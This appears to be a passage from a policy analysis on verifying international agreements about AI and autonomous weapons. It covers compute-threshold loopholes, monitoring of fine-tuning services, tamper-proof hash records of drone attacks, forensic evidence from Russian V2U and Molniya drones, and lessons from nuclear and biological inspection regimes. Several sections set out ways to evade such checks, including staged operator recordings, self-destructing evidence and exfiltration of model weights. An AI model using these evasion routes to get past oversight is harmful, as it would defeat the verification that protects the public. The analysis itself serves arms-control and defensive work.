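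The formula also shows why ordinary fine-tuning rarely reaches the one-third threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and the ratio depends only on the number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues originally trained each model on 550 billion tokens. A modification would need more than 183 billion to exceed the threshold, about 600 times as many as they used to teach the missing biology.

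The Commission intended this result because it wants most developers to be able to adapt models without new paperwork. An agreement about dangerous capabilities could not copy the rule, because the amount of retraining is a poor guide to what the model learned from it.

### Gaining capability without training

A user can also improve a model's results without changing its weights, by letting it work longer on a problem or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for fine-tuning, so the compute used in the largest fine-tuning example would let the same model process 900 million tokens. To someone monitoring the chips, this would look like ordinary use of the model.

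Better software around the model can have a similar effect, for example by giving the model tools, storing its notes or making it check its own work. Engineers can write such software on an ordinary laptop. It could partly compensate for weaknesses such as the poor time management that held back OpenAI's specially trained hacking model. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network without any new training, at a median cost of $168.

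Ansari lists four loopholes in compute thresholds: using extra computation when running a model, fine-tuning below the threshold, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, and enlarging a model after training it below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart target large training runs because these are easier to define than dangerous development. They do not expect the size of a training run to remain a sufficient indicator of danger, and think future agreements may also have to cover later training and use.

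### Where compute monitoring still works

Monitoring is much more promising for a limit on new frontier models. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, for about 29 days. Satellites can still find a facility of roughly that size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take either ten months or ten times as many chips. Building such a data centre takes long enough to give other states some warning before the run begins. The methods collected in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) are also better suited to this scale. They include checking energy use, customs records and large payments, none of which would reveal a hundred chips bought by a company for ordinary work.

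The limit would need regular revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, so the figure no longer identifies only the most advanced models. A higher threshold would be easier to verify, but an agreement to prevent a given capability would need a lower one, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

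Compute monitoring is almost no help in checking drones, because a recognition model that runs on a drone's small computer is small enough that an ordinary workstation can probably retrain it. For cyber tools, monitoring could help delay the next generation of models, but it cannot stop a state from using the models it already has.

The other good use of monitoring is for services that let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers. The developer already has a record of each customer, data set and job, so inspectors can notice small jobs without a compute threshold. An agreement could require the developer to register a hash of every modified model and test the model before the customer may use it. Inspectors could then repeat a random sample of jobs and tests. They could also compare the register with billing records, which Ansari considers usable now, to look for chip-hours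 that don't belong to any declared job.

These checks depend on an accurate register, and they fail if the weights leave the company's servers. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest monitoring network traffic out of the data centre. A complete copy of the trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, far more than the text a single customer normally receives, so sending it all at once should stand out. An employee could still carry the weights out on a disk, so the company would also have to control who can enter the building and what they take out.

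## Checking use after the fact

Monitoring chips will not reveal that an army has retrained a drone's recognition model, but an attack with that drone leaves evidence. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states keep a tamper-proof record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon, so they can later prove that a human ordered it. Kallenborn would rely on evidence that outsiders can gather without the state's help, such as wreckage.

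### Sealing the record of an attack

Armies will not let outsiders watch their battles live, because the information could help an enemy. If an army simply keeps its own recordings, it can edit them before anyone else sees them. Gubrud and Altmann's solution is for the army to keep the recording while a treaty body keeps its hash. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the scheme works as follows:

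1. The army registers every remotely operated weapon. Inspectors check that each weapon and each control console has a working *glass box*, a tamper-proof recorder whose hardware and software are public.
2. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves, possibly with personal keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
3. The console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls and every command, from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to fire. The army keeps this recording.
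4. The console's glass box stores a hash of the recording together with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier".
5. The weapon's glass box detects the shot or launch. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. The console immediately sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's glass box stores a copy. The copy shows that this weapon was in contact with this console.
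7. The treaty body collects the hashes and times during inspections or over a secure connection.
8. Months later, when the recording no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body asks for it, computes its hash and compares the two codes. It can choose attacks at random or ask about a suspicious one.

The hashes take up almost no space. At 32 bytes for a hash and 8 for the time, a million identifiers would fit into 40 megabytes. Armies already routinely record their remote attacks, so Altmann expects the added expense to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. He is probably right about large aircraft, but even a simple tamper-proof recorder would add noticeably to the price of a drone as cheap as the Molniya.

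### Two invented attacks

Suppose the bomb-carrying quadcopter from the inspection example attacks two trucks on the same afternoon. An operator orders the first attack. In the second, the onboard computer releases the bomb by itself, and the operator presses the button afterwards so that there is a record of an order.

| Event | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| The truck appears on the operator's screen | 14:02:18.0 | 15:20:06.9 |
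| The operator marks it | 14:02:31.0 | 15:20:09.1 |
| The console's glass box records the order to fire | 14:02:44.3 | 15:20:09.6 |
| The weapon's glass box detects the release | 14:02:44.9 | 15:20:08.4 |
| The weapon's glass box receives the identifier | 14:02:47.0 | 15:20:12.0 |

Nine months later the treaty body asks for both recordings, and both match their hashes. In the first attack, the drone released the bomb 0.6 seconds after the order. In the second, it released the bomb 1.2 seconds before the order, so the order can't have caused the release, even if the video is genuine. The army can't change the times because the treaty body already has them.

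The hash reveals whether a recording has been altered. If the first truck turned out to be an ambulance, the army might cut a few seconds from the video before handing it over. The shortened file would have a different hash, so the treaty body would know it was not the original. But it wouldn't know what had changed, or whether the cause was editing or a damaged disk. A treaty would need a rule for damaged and missing recordings, or losing the file would be the easiest way to hide a violation.

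Comparing the times also depends on accurate clocks. If the weapon's clock were two seconds slow, the first attack would look like a violation, and if it were two seconds fast, the second would look lawful. The two boxes would have to synchronise their clocks before every flight.

### What a matching record leaves open

The scheme works best for weapons that come back. Most first-person-view drones explode on their targets and would destroy a glass box on board. For these drones, Altmann suggests that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack and the station compute and store both hashes. But the army then controls all the surviving equipment, and nobody can inspect a second recorder on the weapon. The recording also ends before the impact if jamming cuts the link on the final approach.

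An unregistered drone has no glass box. Investigators who learn of an attack from witnesses could search the treaty body's database for an identifier with a matching time. If they found none, the attacker might have used an unregistered drone, but the explosion could also have come from artillery or another army's weapon.

A record can also be valid when the operator exercised very little judgement. In June 2026 Ukraine announced that a new interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian Shahed with 95 percent of the process automated, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The operator of such an interceptor chooses one of the moving targets on a screen and gives the order, and the drone does the rest. If an army attacked people on the ground this way, its records would contain a genuine order for every attack. A hasty approval would violate the agreement only if the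 agreement set a minimum standard for approvals.

The hash shows only that nobody has altered the recording since the hash was made, not that the recorded scene was real. A program could send the order to fire while the console recorded an old video of an operator's hands. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. Someone who staged the scene would have to make it consistent with the weapon's data within seconds, and with anything that satellites or bystanders recorded. That is much harder than editing a video months later, but a state could prepare the deception in advance.

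Altmann himself lists a good deal of unfinished work:

- Engineers still have to develop the glass boxes, the algorithms and the connection to the treaty body, and test them in simulations.
- Someone has to write the rules for weapons that destroy themselves.
- Researchers should investigate whether the scheme can include automatic close-in defences.
- They also need to study possible ways of cheating, and countermeasures, systematically.
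- Hardware tests will need the cooperation of states. Altmann's models include the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries tried out methods for verifying nuclear disarmament.

He also doesn't know whether states will agree to hand over their recordings. Eleven years after the first sketch, the list still began with developing the basic device. The scheme mostly uses existing software, so the delay is probably due more to governments' lack of interest than to technical difficulty. States could start without a treaty by giving their hashes to a trusted intermediary, who would confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A state that expects false accusations would have a reason to do this.

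### Evidence that needs no cooperation

Armies lose many drones when they use them in large numbers, and their opponents can collect the remains. Kallenborn notes that a recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Specialists can also trace its parts and reconstruct how its software works. Watching the attack can provide further evidence. Nearly all of this evidence, whether from the drone or the attack, also has a lawful explanation.

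| Evidence | Why it suggests an autonomous weapon | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No means of receiving commands | Nobody could have chosen the target in flight | A target fixed before launch, or a fibre-optic cable |
| A powerful onboard computer | It could recognise targets | Navigation, or lock-on after a human's choice |
| A very fast reaction | A human on a delayed link would have needed longer | Steering towards a target that a human had already chosen |
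| Many simultaneous attacks | Too few operators to choose every target | Targets chosen before launch |
| Code with a list of target types | The software could search for them | The software only suggested targets to an operator |

A missing antenna is good evidence only if investigators can also rule out a cable. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites a Ukrainian radio expert, Serhii Beskrestnov, who said in September 2025 that Russia was finishing tests of a Molniya drone that its pilot controls through a glass fibre. Such a drone gives off no radio signals even though a human flies it all the way, so investigators would have to look for the fibre or its connector.

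Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous, but small drones may not need one.

The owner can also try to destroy or encrypt the evidence. An autonomous Molniya drone that Ukraine shot down in July 2026 had a separate circuit to blow it up when someone opened the top cover, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports. Military drones may have strong encryption, and investigators rarely have a known copy of the drones' software for comparison.

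Most people with access to wreckage work for one of the sides in the war. A partial exception is Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that traces weapons. It has examined downed Russian drones and found AI in some of them, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. An agreement could give a group like this regular access to wreckage and have it document each drone before the army that recovered it removes any parts.

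### Reaction times and the number of operators

The delay on a radio link can help investigators tell whether a pilot was steering a drone. In Ukraine the signal may lag by two or three seconds. Suppose a truck drives out of a barn and a drone turns towards it half a second later. A pilot on that link could not have seen the truck yet. But investigators would need to know when the truck came into the drone's view and whether someone had already sent the drone to the barn.

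For attacks by many drones, investigators can estimate how many people would have been necessary:

operators ≥ targets × time per decision ÷ duration of the attack

If drones hit 60 separate targets in 90 seconds and a human needs 15 seconds to choose each one, an operator could choose only six in that time, so the attack would need at least 10 operators. That would not be unusual for a drone unit. But if intelligence showed that the unit had only two operators, they could have chosen at most 12 of the 60 targets.

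The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At three seconds per decision, two operators would be enough. One operator could also have marked all 60 targets in 15 minutes before launch, and the drones could then have attacked together. In Auterion's exercise in Hawaii, a single operator marked four vehicles for a swarm. A suspicious count therefore doesn't prove a violation, but it is a good reason to ask for the recordings, which is how Altmann would use it.

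Specialists can sometimes infer from a drone's flight path that a human was controlling it. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero said one of its Lancet drones had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, a feat that might suggest advanced automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot. Bondar accepts their doubts, but nobody has published how often such judgements are right.

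### The V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence published its analysis of a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's claim that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets". The analysts found a Jetson Orin computer inside the drone.

They had also found a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes the connection as two-way, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that a pilot could use it to fly the drone by its camera. The parts therefore showed that the V2U might be able to choose its own targets, but not that it had done so. At the time, the evidence was compatible with the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield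 AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which held that drones with machine learning generally still needed some communication with an operator.

Later wreckage was more informative. Bondar reports that the V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have given them orders after launch. They reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available image recognition program. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The caution is justified, because a drone without a modem could also attack a place that planners had chosen beforehand.

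The most dramatic report about the V2U is weaker evidence. Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven of the drones detected vehicles near a parcel office in the village of Velykyi Burluk and people at a nearby market, formed a circle, and then attacked. Bondar treats this as a decision by the group of drones. But the drones that Ukraine recovered before that summer still had modems, so operators may have directed the attack. Long War Journal is less certain that the drones chose the targets. It suggests that if they did, their software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack both.

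The public evidence on the V2U comes almost entirely from Ukrainian intelligence, Ukrainian soldiers and experts such as Beskrestnov, who works closely with them. As in hacking cases, the victim has the best access to the evidence but also a reason to accuse the attacker. Outsiders can check photographs of a computer or an empty modem slot fairly easily, but they cannot check a description of the software unless Ukraine shares a copy.

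### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Russia then put similar equipment into the much cheaper Molniya. On 3 July 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russian forces had begun to use an autonomous version in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). After the attack he told Radio NV that these drones had no antennas, control channel or satellite navigation (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026).

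On 6 July one of about six drones flying towards the city crashed into a wall near a petrol station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which draws on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others. They believe that Russian planners programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and that it then chose its exact target there, most likely the propane tanks.

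The evidence does not all come from the drone that killed the three people.

| Evidence | Which drones it came from | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage without antennas | Several Molniyas that attacked the city | The Ukrainian forensic team |
| No radio signals | The group of about six that included the fatal drone | Ukrainian officials |
| Jetson Orin computers | Two other drones for certain; accounts differ on the fatal one | The Ukrainian team, reporters who photographed them, and Nvidia, from the photographs |
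| Stored terrain images and code with target types | Accounts differ | Ukrainian experts |

Kramer writes that the computer "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" was not encrypted, which seems to mean the computer in the fatal drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, reads it that way but notes that Kramer's article does not show that drone's wreckage. The Insider, another Russian outlet, says the experts found the computers in other drones. Some of the Molniyas had failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the readable data may well have come from one of those. If so, the data would still be good evidence of what this type of drone can do, but weaker evidence of what Russia had programmed the fatal drone to do that day.

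Nvidia independently confirmed only that the parts were Jetson Orins, which Russia also uses in other weapons. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a cruise missile in August 2026. Bondar told Kramer that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code would be much better proof because it shows what the drone was looking for, but no outside expert has publicly confirmed its contents.

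Even complete evidence might not settle whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. Under the description that diplomats adopted in Geneva two months later, a system does not count as autonomous if the people planning the attack choose the specific target and the timing. Russia could argue that its planners had chosen the petrol station and that the software only decided where to hit it. Ukraine could answer that the target was a propane tank, which no human had picked. Investigators could test whether the software would also attack tanks elsewhere along its route. If it would, Russia's argument would be much weaker.

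### What later discovery can deter

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to prove that no human had chosen the target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that this is difficult because an autonomous drone may leave no operator logs or video. The ten drones in Ukraine's own 2024 test reportedly sent back no pictures. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme reverses the burden of proof, because a state that has promised to record every attack has to explain any missing recording. This is the scheme's main advantage over forensics, but it applies only to states that have accepted the obligation.

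Forensics is much better at exposing a campaign than a single attack. Suppose each autonomous drone has a 1 percent chance of leaving clear evidence behind. Ten drones would have about a 10 percent chance of exposing the violation, and 300 drones would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A government that cares about its reputation therefore has much more reason to avoid using autonomous weapons routinely than to avoid a small trial. If the drones reliably destroy their own computers, even a long campaign may leave little evidence.

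Discovery also has to have consequences. Kallenborn suggests economic or diplomatic sanctions, but expects them to discourage only particularly egregious use. Sanctions would probably matter most to a state that trades widely and is not fighting for its survival. Russia was already under heavy sanctions when it built these drones with restricted American computers, so the threat of more was unlikely to stop it.

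Checking afterwards comes too late for a capability whose first use could be decisive. If the first evidence is an attack, detection takes at least as long as conversion, so the warning margin can't be positive. Suppose an army needs five days to update 50,000 drones and attacks on the sixth. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, seven weeks passed before Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported the investigators' findings on 24 August. An equally fast investigation would identify the weapons long after the 50,000 drones had hit their targets, even if every earlier recording of an attack had been genuine.

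A state that first tries its weapon in combat gives some warning of larger attacks. Ukraine recovered V2Us without modems in October and November 2025, more than half a year before Beskrestnov reported large numbers of autonomous Molniyas. Anyone who took the first finding seriously had time to prepare interceptors that do not depend on jamming. But a state at peace can test its weapon on a closed range and leave no wreckage for others to find.

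## Who inspects, and what an inspection gives away

To find a weapon test on a closed range, outsiders need permission to enter the range or information from someone who works there. A government will care who gets permission to enter, because inspectors may see much more than the test.

### Rivals, treaty bodies and outsiders

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. To check compliance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

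*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares this arrangement with others using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two parties, the states inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation provided the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Two states can arrange mutual visits, but a hundred states would have to arrange them for 4,950 pairs. An international organisation's finding is also harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation.

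A rival's inspectors have the strongest motive both to find a violation and to spy. A treaty body has less reason to spy, but it may struggle to hire people who understand the software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. That comparison overstates the hiring problem for drones, because checking a bomb release takes a good electronics engineer rather than a leading AI researcher.

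A national regulator can have powers that no treaty body gets, as Nevada's gambling regulator does. States already make their nuclear companies keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, which international inspectors check. A similar arrangement could work for AI companies if their government wants them to comply. The regulator's findings would be weak evidence about the government's own army, since the regulator and the army would answer to the same ministers.

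Independent groups can publish without anyone's permission. The Landmine Monitor, which campaigners founded in 1998, reports every year on how countries treat the ban on landmines, using governments' declarations, local researchers and news reports. It has no right to enter a barracks, but landmines injure people in places that researchers can visit. A stored targeting program injures nobody until someone installs it, so a similar group for autonomous weapons would be most useful for documenting attacks.

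Many agreements have no such arrangements. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

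Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states could negotiate outside Geneva, as they did for the ban on cluster munitions. Those talks had a deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners, and 111 states signed the resulting treaty. A similar treaty could create its own inspectors without Russian or American consent, but they would have no right to visit either country.

### The sites Iraq did not declare

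The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the largest inspection system, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. States declare their nuclear facilities and the material in them. Inspectors count and weigh the material, check the layout of the buildings, and leave cameras and seals behind.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq accepted these inspections while it worked on a nuclear weapon at secret sites. The inspectors' job was to check that nobody diverted declared material, and they had little power to look elsewhere. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although in every case the weapons programme ended or came to light before it produced a bomb.

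After Iraq, governments negotiated stronger agreements called Additional Protocols, under which states declare more kinds of sites and inspectors can visit places where they suspect secret work, interview people and wipe surfaces for particles of nuclear material. Baker knows of no major failure of this stronger system. That is encouraging, but there were only a few known attempts to cheat, and an undiscovered programme would not appear in his record.

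The experience in Iraq is particularly relevant to software because a state can move software to an undeclared computer in seconds. Inspectors also have no software equivalent of the cloth that picks up uranium particles. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that treaty checks have relied on physical measurements that experts can validate independently. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could use a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz think methods for examining the inside of a trained AI model are still too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

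### Visits when the evidence is code

Treaties combine several kinds of access. A *declaration* is a state's own list of what it has and where. On *routine visits*, inspectors check the list at the declared sites. In a *challenge inspection*, they go to a place they suspect, whether or not the state declared it. *Managed access* lets the host protect secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment.

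| Access | Armed drones | Cyber tools | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Aircraft, consoles, software versions and test ranges | Units and offices; a list of tools would soon be out of date | Data centres, training jobs and modified models |
| Routine visit | Hashes and circuits of a random sample | The contents of declared computers, if the host shows them | Job records and samples of the training data |
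| Challenge inspection | Hidden workshops and stores of aircraft | An undeclared office, perhaps after its disks have gone | A small group of chips, perhaps without the weights |
| Managed access | The bomb release, with navigation closed off | Very little, because the evidence is itself secret | Tests on the host's premises, without a copy of the weights |

Even a false declaration can be useful. Baker observes that a state that must give locations and quantities has to tell more detailed lies, which a single visit may then expose. If an army declares which software version each drone carries, finding one drone with a different version shows that the declaration is wrong.

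The IAEA decides how often to visit by estimating how long it would take to turn diverted material into a weapon. Depending on the material, it visits every one, three or twelve months. By the same reasoning, if an army could convert a fleet in five days, inspectors would have to visit at least every few days. Remote monitoring is more practical at that pace. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international organisations use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They recommend it as the main method for an AI treaty, with visits to investigate anything unusual.

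Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand challenge inspections since 1997 but have never done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that states hesitate to accuse a violator with a powerful protector, and propose that unusual use of computing power should trigger an inspection automatically. This could work for a large data centre, but not for an office where ten engineers are adapting drone software, because their work would not set off the trigger.

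Delays in access are also a much bigger problem for code than for chemicals. Under the chemical convention, the host can keep inspectors out of a suspected site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Chemical residues may survive a hasty clean-up, but a technician can wipe or remove every disk in a building in that time.

Managed access creates a similar problem. The chemical convention lets the host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Chemical inspectors can still sample the tank next to a covered computer, but an inspector looking for a program needs to use the computer. An agreement on software would have to settle beforehand which parts must stay open to inspectors, as Mittelsteadt's verification zones would do for a drone.

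### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons since 1975, but it has no standing system to check that they comply. States file yearly reports that nobody verifies. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

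The technology is part of the reason. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The factory around it may also contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Limiting quantities would not help much either, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock.

From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that included declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Daley also lists disputes over export controls, which some members wanted to loosen. He considers the technology one reason the politics were so difficult, not the sole cause of the failure.

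Comparisons with other treaties support him. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues rated the strength of verification in 31 agreements on a 100-point scale, based on features such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, and the researchers think political conditions explain these better than danger does. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what treaties provide for, not how many violations inspectors find.

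The gap has not closed since. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and equipment. That would increase the number of ordinary workplaces inspectors have to examine. Agreements on drone software or fine-tuning would face the same difficulty.

### People and purchases

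Inspectors found part of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, and most of its biological one, only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). An insider can tell inspectors which one of thousands of servers to examine. But a treaty can't rely on chance defections, so it has to make it safer for insiders to report violations.

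Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations. To do so, an engineer needs a way to reach the treaty body without the employer's knowledge, and a law against punishing people who report in good faith. That law would have to override secrecy rules, because evidence of a military violation will nearly always be classified. A cheating government can ignore the law and charge the engineer with treason. Protected reporting is therefore more promising inside companies, where the government may want to hear about a violation. But a small team retraining a model has far fewer potential informants than a nuclear programme with thousands of workers.

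Insiders can also be wrong, or work for a rival, so inspectors should follow up a report with questions and a visit before anyone treats it as proof. Under the Additional Protocols, the IAEA can interview people who work in a nuclear programme, and an AI treaty could give its inspectors the same right.

Purchases give outsiders another way to check a state's account. Between 2002 and 2006 Syria bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation. It told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the delivery after the destruction of a building that the agency later concluded was very likely a secret reactor. The barite alone would have proved little, but the conflicting explanations made the official account much less credible.

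Data purchases may reveal more about fine-tuning than chip purchases do. For example, a firm with no declared work in biology might pay virologists for hundreds of difficult exam questions. For drones, inspectors could compare the number of onboard computers ordered with the number of aircraft declared. A state could still avoid detection by buying through front companies, or by making the parts and data itself.

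Training records and test ranges could help in a similar way. An army that plans to use autonomous drones will eventually write manuals and hold exercises, although Ukrainian operators can learn some autonomous functions within a day. An agreement could require states to announce live trials of armed drones and keep the recordings. START I similarly banned most attempts to hide data from missile test flights. A state that failed to announce a trial would then violate the agreement, even if nobody could establish which software it had tested.

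### Access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement can work only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

They express the first condition mathematically. If we leave out the cost of building the weapon, which they assume is small, it becomes

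[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, such as a month.
- τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the most that the other side can offer the state for complying.
- G is what the state would gain by having the weapon, compared with being caught without it.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. The loss includes successful attempts because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns of a finished weapon.

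Suppose *S* is 10 and *G* is 40. If a secret effort has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each month, monitoring needs at least a 16 percent chance of detecting it each month. If the chance of success rises to 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why dormant capability is so difficult for an agreement to control. When the hardware already exists, a secret effort can succeed quickly, so inspectors need much more access to deter it.

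More access brings the agreement closer to the limit that the second condition sets. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Iraq shows how this can happen. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam from assassination. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support the view that he feared for his own security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between inspection and Saddam's security there would have been no war in 2003,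 which is much harder to establish.

Inspections can also expose weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed them partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it relied on other countries not knowing this.

The INF Treaty shows how inspections can limit what they reveal. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections in its own factories. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring at a few sites. At the gate of the monitored Soviet factory, American inspectors could use a scanner to see whether a missile was of the banned type without learning the technical details of the permitted ones.

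Of the cases here, cyber tools are the hardest to inspect without giving away secrets. An army might show a drone's bomb release without revealing how the aircraft navigates. But an inspector who sees the secret software flaw that a cyber tool relies on can use it or warn the manufacturer, so showing the tool may destroy its value. A developer that opens its fine-tuning to inspection mainly risks revealing its training methods and data, which matter more to competitors than to enemy militaries.

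A neutral treaty body could in principle report only whether a state has complied and keep everything else confidential. Both sides have to believe that it will do so, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gave other states good reason to doubt it.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better sensors can make the problem worse, even though they let states learn more without entering buildings. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare and monitor every AI training run above a certain size. Software that searches the monitoring data for a forbidden run can also reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments, or how many of a country's chips are out of order. With power readings, job advertisements and research papers, it might even estimate when the next model will be ready. The host also has to consider what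 a future AI system could learn from data that the other side has stored.

Daley expects the host to respond by restricting the data, which leaves the other side less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand more access, and the host's fear of spying grows. Better analysis may therefore reduce the range of terms that both sides can accept.

The Cold War record is a partial counterexample to Daley's argument. Satellites improved monitoring in the 1960s, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. But satellites needed no cooperation from the host, and an image of a silo revealed little beyond the silo. Daley's argument applies to detailed records that the host hands over, from which each new method of analysis can extract more. No negotiation on AI has tested the argument yet.

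Daley's remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is to make the evidence of compliance technically separable from everything else and to let the host check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement, engineers would test how much a monitoring system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its results with other data. The scanner at the Soviet factory gate is a good model because inspectors used it to answer a narrow question about each missile. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown filterability would work against a state.

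Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs already do some of this, and Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks.

These methods protect a file's contents, but the timing of registrations can still reveal information. If an army registers a new hash for one type of drone every day for a week, a rival may guess that the drone faces a serious problem, such as a new form of jamming. A proof also limits only what the proof itself reveals, and intelligence services can still combine it with satellite images and intercepted messages. The proof can't show that the host has declared every computer, or determine how much doubt a government should accept.

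### A company's promise about its robots

In October 2022 six companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree Robotics, promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. Their letter, which appears in full in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), named nobody to check compliance. The companies said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

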